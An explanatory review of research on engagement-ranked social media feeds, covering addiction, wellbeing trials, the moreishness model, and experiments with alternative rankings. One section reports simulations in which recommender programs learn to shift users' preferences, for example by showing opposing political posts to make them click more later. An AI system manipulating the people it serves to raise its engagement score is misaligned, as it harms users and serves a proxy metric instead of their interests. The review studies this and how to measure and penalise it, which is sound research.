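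The mobile-internet trial supports a causal effect on attention, though not one specific to short videos. There is also some experimental evidence on sleep. People in the *Digital Addiction* experiment who received payments or could set limits were less likely to say that their phones made them lose sleep, and Castelo's participants reported sleeping slightly longer. Both results are self-reported. Ordinary viewing records can show that someone was watching at 3 a.m., but not whether they would otherwise have been asleep.

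### What is known about teenagers

Much of the public debate concerns children, but most of these trials studied adults. Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment were 34 on average. The main effects were similar among those under 30, but their average age was 24, so this doesn't tell us much about 13-year-olds.

Teenagers might be more vulnerable than adults. Allcott and colleagues suggest that teenagers may form habits more easily and be less aware of their self-control problems. They may also gain more, particularly if they use social media to find people like themselves who don't live nearby. A time limit may help an adult who wants to spend less time online, but a teenager who doesn't want to cut back is unlikely to set one.

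People who blame smartphones and social media for worsening mental health often point to national trends. Depression and anxiety in the United States began to rise around 2010, as smartphones and social media were spreading quickly, and rates of self-harm and suicide rose among teenagers. The timing suggests a link, and similar trends in other countries make purely American explanations less likely. But many other things changed during those years, and national trends don't show whether the teenagers who used social media most were the ones whose mental health got worse.

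From 2008 to 2022, psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram had an effect about 17% as large in that age group. As the researchers also point out, this doesn't show that Instagram caused 17% of the rise, because a few people leaving for five weeks is very different from a whole generation joining over 15 years.

Better evidence is starting to come from schools that restrict phones. According to Allcott and colleagues, a growing number of studies find that such rules can improve students' wellbeing, academic results or both. These studies compare schools or states that adopted rules with others that did not, which avoids some of the problems with surveys of individuals. But a ban on phones in class also stops texting and games, and students can still scroll in the evening, so the studies don't isolate the effect of feeds.

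### Addiction or habit?

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a case about addictive design, but psychologists still disagree about whether "addiction" is the right word, partly because definitions vary. Economists such as Allcott call something addictive if it is habit-forming and people use it more than they would choose in advance. By that standard, the payment and time-limit results are evidence of addiction.

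The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction. People with the disorder keep gambling despite harmful consequences and have difficulty controlling it. The manual has no corresponding diagnosis for social media, so researchers have no agreed clinical criteria for addiction to it and no reliable count of how many users are addicted.

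Questionnaires can give very high estimates of addiction. In the *Digital Addiction* sample, 84% of people often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as a sign of moderate addiction, and 41% had at least one sign of more severe addiction. But more than 70% said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, and many of them may have been turning off an alarm or looking for messages. Far fewer said their phone use harmed their work or studies, which is closer to what a clinician would want to know. Only 19% felt their phones made their lives worse.

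Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an opinion piece that opposes the lawsuits, quotes the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi on whether heavy social media use is an addiction. Some researchers think a diagnosis is justified because heavy use resembles recognised addictions, including loss of control and symptoms similar to withdrawal. Others reply that the evidence relies on self-reports, that important findings haven't been replicated, and that many heavy users function normally unless they already had other problems. Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious damage to their lives, but not for the vast majority.

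For most of the others, habit is a plausible alternative to addiction. A person who opens Instagram at every bus stop may be responding to the bus stop, without any strong craving. Turner and colleagues' study of Twitter users gives some support to this, since the behaviour of frequent posters looked more like habit but had no measurable relation to their wellbeing. Habits can be harmless or even useful, and breaking one may only require moving an app off the home screen, whereas an addiction may require professional help.

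The *Digital Addiction* experiment offers some support for this view. People reduced their use by 39% for $2.50 an hour, well below the American minimum wage, so few can have been helpless. But smokers also cut down when cigarettes become more expensive, so the result isn't decisive. The payments also led people only to cut back, which is easier than quitting. Castelo's participants had agreed to go without mobile internet completely, and only about a quarter managed it for ten days.

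But unwanted use can matter even if nobody has a disorder. Someone who spends 48 minutes a day on an app they meant to close loses 292 hours a year, and has a reasonable complaint whether a psychologist calls the cause an addiction or a habit. Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to apply this to product features. A feature is merely engaging if people choosing in advance would keep it, and addictive if they would choose to be without it but use it anyway. Both kinds increase viewing time, so engagement data can't distinguish them.

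The choice people make in advance may not always be the better one. Someone who plans on Sunday to study on Thursday evening may be exhausted by then and need to watch something silly. The plan may have been unrealistic, in which case some of the 48 minutes would reflect a sensible change of mind. However, people who received payments or limits said afterwards that their screen time was closer to their ideal, and 78% kept using limits they could have dropped. This suggests that most of them still agreed with their original plan.

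Nesi also has a reason for using "addiction" narrowly that should appeal to critics of the platforms. If every user is called an addict, people may focus on diagnosing individuals instead of fixing the product. The claim that a design seriously harms a small group is easier to defend than the claim that it addicts everyone.

### Four harms and the evidence for them

The evidence is best for lost time, meaning time that people would have chosen beforehand to spend on something else. It comes from a randomised trial that recorded phone use automatically, and participants backed up their stated wishes by setting limits and giving up money. The estimate of how much time is lost depends on a model, and the amount may be different on today's short-video feeds. Allcott and colleagues value the loss at $4.62 per person every three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. This is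 less than even the low estimate of what one platform is worth to them, so a person can waste time on an app and still be glad to have it.

There is also good evidence that leaving Facebook slightly improves adults' mood, with weaker support for Instagram. Leaving Facebook for five weeks was about 22% as effective as psychological treatments such as mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, which improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average. The gain is modest, but leaving Facebook is much cheaper than therapy. The effect could be larger if everyone left, but only the study of early Facebook measured anything close to this collective effect. There is no comparable trial for short-video feeds.

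The evidence that feeds harm attention and sleep is weaker. In one randomised trial, people did better on an objective attention test, but the trial blocked all mobile internet, not just feeds, and most participants didn't comply. In large reviews, people who watch more short videos, or struggle to control their watching, have worse attention, but this may partly reflect existing differences between them and other people. The experimental effects on sleep are small and self-reported. Harm to either is plausible, especially for people who scroll in bed, but its size is unknown.

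Severe harm to a minority is the hardest to assess, because average effects can hide it. Suppose leaving Facebook improved the mood of 2% of users by three standard deviations, a very large change, and did nothing for the rest. The average improvement would be 0.06 standard deviations, almost exactly what the election trial found. A tiny benefit for everyone would give the same average. The trial found no clear difference in benefit between people who started out in a better or worse emotional state, which counts somewhat against the idea that a few people benefited greatly. But the 2018 trial found larger benefits among those who started out worse.

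The people at greatest risk are also the least likely to appear in such trials. Someone who can't stop using an app may refuse to join a study about quitting, and in Castelo's trial, those who dropped out had worse mental health at the start. Tang and colleagues cite research that links problematic short-video use to suicidal thoughts and self-injury, but this too is a correlation, and people in crisis may be using the videos to cope. Clinicians such as Nesi see people whose use has seriously damaged their lives. This is good reason to think severe cases exist, but it can't show how common they are or how many of those people would have been well without the feed.

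## 2019 to 2022: models of why more use can mean less benefit

The revealed-preference assumption comes from economics. If someone can buy either tea or coffee and buys tea, economists conclude that the person prefers tea. Paul Samuelson developed this approach in 1938, partly because nobody could measure satisfaction directly. Platforms can't measure it directly either, so they treat a longer visit as a sign of a happier user.

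The experiments on reduced use make this hard to accept as a general rule. People who had been choosing to use Facebook felt slightly better without it, and Allcott and colleagues attributed 31% of use to self-control problems. But people also stay on an app because they are enjoying it, so a company can't assume that a long visit is bad. It needs to know whether the person stayed because of enjoyment or a lack of self-control.

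Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They assume the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so greed can't explain anything that goes wrong. They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

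### An impulsive system and a deliberate one

The model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the person really wants. Four numbers describe a visit:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested |
| W | Value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes |
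| q | Probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more |
| p | Probability that an item appeals to system 1, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to |

Kleinberg and his co-authors call p the moreishness of the content, after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

A visit starts with items that system 2 wants. Let N be their expected number. After the user watches one item, system 2 is back where it started with probability q, so N = 1 + qN, which gives N = 1/(1 − q). Each of these items is worth v but takes up time worth W, so their total expected gain is (v − W)/(1 − q).

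Once system 2 has had enough, the user can leave only if the last item didn't appeal to system 1. With probability p it did, and the user watches another, after which the same thing can happen again. If M is the expected number of these unwanted items, then M = p(1 + M), so M = p/(1 − p). They are worth nothing to system 2 and each costs W, for an expected loss of pW/(1 − p). Putting the two parts together:

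expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, based on how visits usually go. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away.

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the user wants ten items on average and gains 1 from each.

| Moreishness p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Benefit |
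|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

If p rises any further, the user quits and the session length drops from 20 to zero. So the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quitting "cold turkey", and point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

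### Why session length can't settle the question

The company can record how long people stay but not how much they benefit. In this example, sessions in its A/B tests would get longer with every increase in moreishness, up to the point where the user quits, but they would also get longer if the content improved. With p at 0.9, the average session is 19 items and the benefit is 1. If the company instead kept p at zero and raised q to 18/19, by finding content that holds system 2's interest for longer, the average session would also be 19 items but the benefit would be 19.

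The number of people who open the app is another clue, because people differ in what else they could be doing. By the same formula, someone whose time is worth 1.5 per item instead of 1 quits once p passes about 0.77. So as moreishness rises, fewer people stay, but those who do have longer sessions. Better content should instead raise both session length and the number of users. This gives companies a reason to care about retention, provided their tests last long enough for people to quit.

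Surveys can help too. If reported satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish. A company has far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to decide how far to trust the engagement data. Later experiments went further and ranked posts by what users said they wanted.

### When moreish content is also better

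Moderately moreish content can benefit users more than the least moreish content, because people often enjoy the things they find hard to stop watching. Suppose that in the example above, the value of an item rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + p. The benefit then increases from 10 at p = 0 to 14 at p = 0.5, and peaks at about 14.7 when p is 0.68. It then falls to 10 at p = 0.9 and reaches zero just above p = 0.95.

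Session length rises throughout. A company that could measure benefit would stop when sessions averaged about 12 items, while one that maximised session length would continue until they averaged more than 29. A company that tried to eliminate unwanted viewing would choose p = 0 and give up almost a third of the possible benefit.

Engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit even when nothing is moreish. For someone who wants to fix a tap, a platform might replace a few good videos with a long series that explains the job slowly. If q rises to 0.95 and v falls to 1.4, the session doubles to 20 items but the benefit falls from 10 to 8. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that produces the longest sessions is worse for users than the best available content, it is either more moreish or holds their interest for longer while giving them less value per item. If nothing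 on the platform is very moreish and everything has roughly the same value, maximising engagement works well for users.

The interface matters as well as the content. Autoplay makes the same videos more moreish because it removes a moment when system 2 could have taken over. A list of thumbnails restores that moment but gives system 1 more chances to be tempted. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of appealing to system 1, there is a 65% chance that at least one in a list of ten will.

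Reminders to take a break have the opposite effect to autoplay. Suppose p = 0.9, and the company replaces a random tenth of the items with reminders that have no value, never tempt system 1 and leave system 2 as interested as before. The average session falls from 19 items to about 15, including the reminders, and the benefit rises from 1 to about 4.6. With p = 0, the same reminders would reduce the benefit from 10 to 8.9. So a single experiment with break reminders may be a poor guide to how they would work on a different feed.

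### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that items are independent, as if the platform drew each one from the same large pool. Real feeds adapt to the user's reactions, so the value and moreishness of the items can change during a visit.

A more serious problem is that the model assumes users know their average benefit from opening the app. Suppose someone thinks p is 0.5 when it is really 0.95. They expect a benefit of 9, but on average they watch 19 unwanted items and get −9. They may keep coming back because they expect the next visit to go better. Allcott and colleagues found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, so this probably happens to some extent. If so, people can keep using an app that makes them worse off, and high retention doesn't prove that they benefit.

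The model also holds fixed W, the value of doing something else. In a product market trap, though, being off the app is worse when friends are on it, which lowers W and makes people less likely to quit.

The model also assumes that tastes don't change, so using the app today doesn't create a habit or a new interest. Allcott and colleagues, however, found clear evidence of habit formation, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that changes in taste may play a major role in overuse. Kleinberg and colleagues also didn't estimate p, q or v from real users, so their model explains how engagement and benefit can diverge, but not how much they diverge on any actual platform.

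### Could a ranker gain by changing its users?

If tastes can change, a ranker could in principle increase engagement by changing them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that social media algorithms already do this. He argued that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so an algorithm that maximises clicks learns to make users more extreme. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this passage. It accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubts that today's systems do, because changing people is hard and a ranker probably gains much more by showing them what they already like.

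*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a simple example of how the incentive could arise. A program shows a simulated user 30 political posts, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each one. One user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. The researchers built in a rule, loosely based on studies of polarisation, that seeing posts from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75%.

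A program that maximised only the chance of the next click would show this user 30 left-wing posts and get about 12 clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that showing eight right-wing posts first raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts to 75%. The program would get about one click from those eight posts and 16 or 17 from the remaining 22, about 17 in total. When Kasirzadeh and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks, the program learned a strategy of this kind for every simulated user except the centrist. It briefly tested what the user liked, then showed mostly opposing posts, and finally showed the posts the user had become more likely to click on.

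*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that training a ranker to maximise only the next click can fail to stop it from learning to improve its score by changing the data it later receives. The paper calls this kind of change auto-induced distributional shift. For example, a program trained to predict clicks could become more accurate by driving away unpredictable users. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if such a change would improve the program's score, and hidden if the way the program learns keeps it from discovering this.

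In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains half a point in the current round but loses a whole point in the next. The program learns only from the current round's points, so it should always defect, and ordinary learning programs almost always did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, a technique called population-based training. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Programs that had cooperated in the previous round tended to have higher scores when the researchers compared them, so they were more likely to be kept.

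Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect on a simulated news site, which they programmed so that showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic. Population-based training made the program's predictions accurate sooner, but also made readers' interests change faster and further. The researchers tried moving the programs between copies of the site so that none could benefit from its own earlier choices, which had worked well in the simpler tests but did not work well here.

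Companies do something similar when they A/B test several ranking models and keep the winner. Even if each model predicts only the next click, one that happens to change users in a way that improves its results is more likely to win. But launch tests typically last only a week or two, so the improvement would have to appear quickly.

### Estimating the change before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies predict how a new ranker would change users' tastes before they launch it. A company would first train a model on records of what its feed offered and what people chose. The model would infer people's tastes from their choices and predict how those tastes change over time. The company could then run the new ranker on simulated users and see how their tastes change.

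It also needs a way to tell whether a change is a problem, since people's tastes change for good reasons too. Carroll and colleagues compare the outcome with the users' original tastes and with the tastes they would have developed if the feed had picked items at random. They then calculate how valuable the ranker's recommendations would be to someone with each set of tastes.

They tested this on simulated users who became more predictable if their tastes moved in certain directions. One ranker maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. A third also used reinforcement learning, but its score included how valuable its recommendations were when judged by both reference points.

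| Value of the recommendations | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with reference points |
|---|---|---|---|
| By users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the tastes a random feed would produce | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term ranker got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations had no value when judged by users' original tastes. The short-sighted ranker also changed people's tastes, though less, so a ranker can influence users without planning ahead. The third ranker did much better against both reference points but got about 30% less engagement than the long-term ranker, which would be a large loss for a company whose income depends on engagement.

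The simulation can't show how large these effects would be in reality, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-term ranker would act on its incentive. Their reference points are also debatable. Someone who comes to love opera through a feed has moved away from their original tastes, and perhaps from the tastes a random feed would have produced, but few people would call that harm. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when it can change what people want. Each can either permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

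### Do real feeds act on the incentive?

The simulations show that the incentive can exist and that ordinary training methods can lead a program to act on it. But the researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users changed. To show that a real feed does the same, researchers would have to show that its recommendations change what people want, that the change increases engagement, and that the ranker chooses those recommendations for this reason. Kasirzadeh and Evans define the last condition precisely, saying that a ranker exploits its influence if the same training would have produced different recommendations if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

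There is good evidence that a real feed can change people's opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. A random group of people who had been using the date-ordered feed switched to the algorithmic one for about seven weeks. Compared with those who didn't switch, they became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the date-ordered one had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm.

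This doesn't show that X's ranker gained engagement by changing anyone's views. The algorithmic feed contained more conservative posts, which could have influenced users as a side effect, and it may have been more engaging simply because it suited their existing tastes. The experiment also found no significant change in party loyalty or in hostility towards the other party. That is some evidence against Russell's claim that feeds make people more extreme, although seven weeks may be too short for such a change to appear.

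The bedtime campaign had lasting effects. Luo and colleagues think the system had mainly discovered interests that people already had, although the effects could easily look like a change in taste. It may not be possible to tell from viewing records alone whether a feed has learned its users' tastes or changed them.

The incentive to change people is probably strongest where a company trains its ranker on long-term results. Kuaishou's retention program is an example, but its published results don't cover whether users' tastes changed. The incentive also depends on how easily a system can influence people, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) explains that it is weak when doing so is very difficult.

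Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) wrote that the evidence on those three popular concerns was mixed and that almost every paper used different definitions.

A platform could investigate this more directly by giving one random group a ranker trained on long-term engagement and another group one trained on immediate engagement, then showing both groups the same random selection of videos after several months. If the first group's choices had become easier to predict, the long-term ranker had probably changed their tastes. The company could then check its records for the pattern in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, in which the ranker loses some clicks at first and gains more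 later.

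## 2020 to 2026: experiments that change the feed

Trials that pay people to leave an app compare having it with not having it. Companies and regulators usually have to choose between versions of the app. Several experiments have compared versions by letting people keep the app and changing what it shows them.

### Putting the feed in date order

The simplest alternative to engagement ranking is to show the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The researchers moved some consenting users to a newest-first feed and compared them over three months with users who kept the normal one.

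People with date-ordered feeds spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They also saw more political posts, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language and more posts from politically moderate friends. But the trial found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

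Date order removed Facebook's measures against low-quality posts along with the rest of its ranking, which may explain why untrustworthy posts rose even if engagement ranking promotes misinformation. In Twitter's long-running date-ordered group, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher than in the ranked feed. Date order also favours frequent posters, since an account that posts twenty times a day gets twenty places in the feed. The Facebook trial therefore measured the effect of dropping the whole ranking, not the effect of dropping engagement while keeping the quality measures.

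### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with people's own opinions of the tweets. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets Twitter's ranked feed would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked each person about every tweet.

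The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They made readers feel angrier (0.27) but also slightly happier (0.12). Asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people rated the ranked ones 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking makes people spend more time on the site, so ranking increased use but only very slightly increased how much people said they wanted to see the tweets.

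The researchers then simulated a third feed from each person's ten highest-rated tweets, out of about twenty. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the ranked feed. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the ranked feed.

This complicates the two-system model, which treats people's deliberate preferences as the ones that matter, because people may deliberately want to read attacks on their opponents. People could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy in ranking the less hostile of the tied tweets first, which greatly reduced hostility without including more tweets from people's own side. Nobody used either simulated feed, though, and a real platform would choose from far more than twenty tweets.

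### Turning hostility up and down

A browser extension can also rearrange a live feed without the platform's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this for 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of what people normally saw.

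The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the page, and people saw 91% fewer of them than a comparison group did. In the other, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, and people saw 23% more.

Afterwards, everyone rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen less hostility were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Each estimate is imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But the two experiments changed the feed in opposite directions and got opposite results, which makes chance a less likely explanation. About three-quarters of the participants hadn't noticed any effect on their feeds, so few of them can have been answering to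 please the researchers.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test across Facebook, Reddit and X. They tested five ranking algorithms, three chosen through a competition among researchers and two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension re-ranked the desktop feeds of about 6,657 people, using one of the five for each person, while 2,729 others kept their normal feeds. They measured polarisation with an index that combined people's feelings towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends in the other party.

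| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
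| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, with an average of −0.027. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, because they became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

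The researchers had planned to examine ten outcomes, and the polarisation result passed only the usual 5% threshold. If none of the rankers had any effect and the ten outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would pass. The similar result on X makes this one more believable. Responses also fell from 16,823 on the first survey to 3,739 on the last, though people dropped out of the treated and comparison groups at similar rates.

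### Adding surveys and quality to the score

A company can rank posts for engagement and other goals at once by adding terms to the score. To add a term for satisfaction, it asks a small random sample of users about particular posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. It then trains a model on the answers to predict what any user would say about any post. The predicted answer gets a weight in the score, as a predicted like does. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using such surveys.

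In the invented example of the tutorial and the quarrel, the quarrel scored 1.31 and the tutorial 0.65 when comments had a weight of 15. Suppose the model also predicts that 70% of viewers like this one would call the tutorial worth their time, and 40% would say the same about the quarrel. The tutorial ranks first if this prediction has a weight above 2.2.

Real predictions are much less clear-cut. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If such a model is well calibrated, its predictions vary only a fifth as much as people's answers do. It might predict 58% for the tutorial and 52% for the quarrel. The weight would then have to exceed 11 to change their order, and a weight that large would also magnify the model's mistakes.

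Surveys can still reveal errors that engagement data doesn't show. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking people, as they watched, how well a video matched their interests. When the company's earlier rules identified something as a person's true interest, they were right only 48.3% of the time. *Retentive Relevance*, by Meta researchers Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, proposes asking people whether they intend to come back for similar content, which brings the survey closer to what the company wants.

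The wording of a survey question affects the answers. People often answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Would this post make people angry?" Most people give a four or five on a five-point scale, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can also look for an innocuous question whose answers justify removing posts it already wanted to demote.

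A quality signal is a score for a post, regardless of who is viewing it. It may come from paid raters, from a model trained on their ratings, or from a simple rule. For example, LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice, and Facebook has used how much traffic a website gets from sources other than Facebook. Another signal is approval from people who usually disagree. In a 2020 study, Facebook found that comments that drew reactions from across the political spectrum tended to be much better than those popular with one side.

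Some of these signals have done well in tests. When Facebook added the predicted "worth your time" answer to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another test, Facebook predicted which posts people would dismiss with the small X in the corner. Using these predictions in the ranking reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10% and raised the share of posts that people called worth their time.

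### A score for depth

*Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a content depth score as a quality signal for short videos. The score runs from 0, for videos that mainly amuse or move people, to 6, for videos that teach a general principle. A video that demonstrates a method gets 3, and one that explains a mechanism gets 4. A language model scored about 150,000 videos using their captions, categories and transcripts. On a test set, it gave the same score as human raters 78% of the time.

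The researchers then trained 13 recommendation programs on viewing records and scored the depth of each program's top 20 videos on a scale from 0 to 100. A list of 18 comedy clips, one cooking demonstration at level 3 and one video at level 6 would score 7.5. On the full dataset, the programs scored between 6.7 and 7.6, compared with 6.6 for videos picked at random.

Deng and colleagues conclude that recommenders favour shallow videos. But all 13 recommenders did slightly better than random selection on the full dataset, which suggests that the supply of videos was already shallow and the recommenders did little to change that. Earlier ranking may have shaped this supply, since the records came from a real platform whose own system had presumably chosen much of what people saw.

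The comparison involved no live users, so it can't show whether deeper feeds would make people better off or drive them away. A video can also be valuable without being deep. Dance and comedy typically score 0, but someone who opens an app to laugh after work may reasonably want them. A short visual demonstration can also score 0, because a video without a usable transcript counts as having no depth in these lists. The score might work well as one of several terms in a ranking formula, or as an option for users who ask for it.

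### When better ranking means more viewing

More viewing can also mean the ranking has improved. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommendation system as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix introduced during the period.

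The second group watched for 0.37% more hours and started 1.2% more distinct titles. For someone who watches two hours a day, the extra viewing would be about 27 seconds a day. The number of titles watched for at least half an hour on the first day, or finished if shorter, was 1.3% higher, and the group gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings.

Aridor and colleagues explain the increase with a simple model. When a system has little data on who would enjoy a less popular title, it tends to recommend a hit, and a viewer who doesn't want the hit may watch nothing. A better system needs less data to find the people who would enjoy the less popular title, so some viewers who would have closed the app find something to watch. The results fit this account. Recommendations and viewing shifted from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, and a larger share of viewing started from a recommendation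 instead of a search.

People found more titles they liked, but the share of titles they watched for at least half an hour fell very slightly, as did the share they gave a thumbs-up. The researchers, who all worked at Netflix, think the better system led people to try a few extra titles they were less keen on.

This is good evidence that engagement can rise because the recommendations are more useful. Some of the extra viewing may still have been unwanted, since the experiment didn't measure whether people had meant to stop earlier. Unlike users of most social apps, Netflix users also pay a subscription and choose from a page of titles, many of which last an hour or more.

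### Like counts, settings and time limits

Some experiments change the interface but not the ranking. Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts. According to internal documents in a Massachusetts court case against Meta, 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to turn the option on themselves. When Instagram hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. Another internal study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative comparison with others by 2% and had no effect on general wellbeing.

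On most platforms, at most a few percent of people use optional controls, apart from following accounts. Between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the ranked feed. Young people told Meta that changing their notification settings felt overwhelming. One platform increased the use of a control up to tenfold by making it easier to find.

The time limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment were far more popular, but most people couldn't immediately override them. An app whose reminder has an "ignore" button would probably have a smaller effect.

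None of these tests removed autoplay or infinite scroll, or otherwise changed how one item leads to the next. Kim and Lee replaced swiping with clicking for every student, so their results can't show how much that change reduced viewing.

### How much use do other objectives cost?

Dropping the whole ranking greatly reduces the time people spend on a platform, but adjusting it seems to have little effect. In the six-month trial, the five rankers together reduced active time by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and increased it by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues take the result on X as a sign that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best possible for its business. The effect on X depended on the ranker, since one of the five, Diverse Approval, reduced time there.

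Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, visits, likes or reshares during their one-week trial. People who saw less hostility reshared slightly less, 0.46% of posts compared with 0.74%, and the other measures also tended towards less activity, so a larger trial might have detected a small drop. Both extensions worked only on computers, so these results don't cover phones, where most people use social media.

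Changes that reduce use at first can increase it over a longer period. Facebook's quality measures reduced the number of posts people saw by about 0.4% after a month, but they increased use in the long run, as did YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos. The evidence on surveys is less public. Several companies told Cunningham and colleagues that predicted answers to at least one of their survey questions were associated with higher long-term retention, but some other questions showed no such link.

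However, a company may have to accept a lasting drop in retention to make some socially useful changes. Reducing partisan attacks is one example, since Cunningham found that they tend to raise retention.

### Do users feel better?

While using X, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale than the comparison group did, and their sadness about 4 points lower. In the other experiment, anger and sadness rose by similar amounts. But when Piccardi and colleagues asked participants after the study how they had felt over the previous week, they found no significant difference in emotions.

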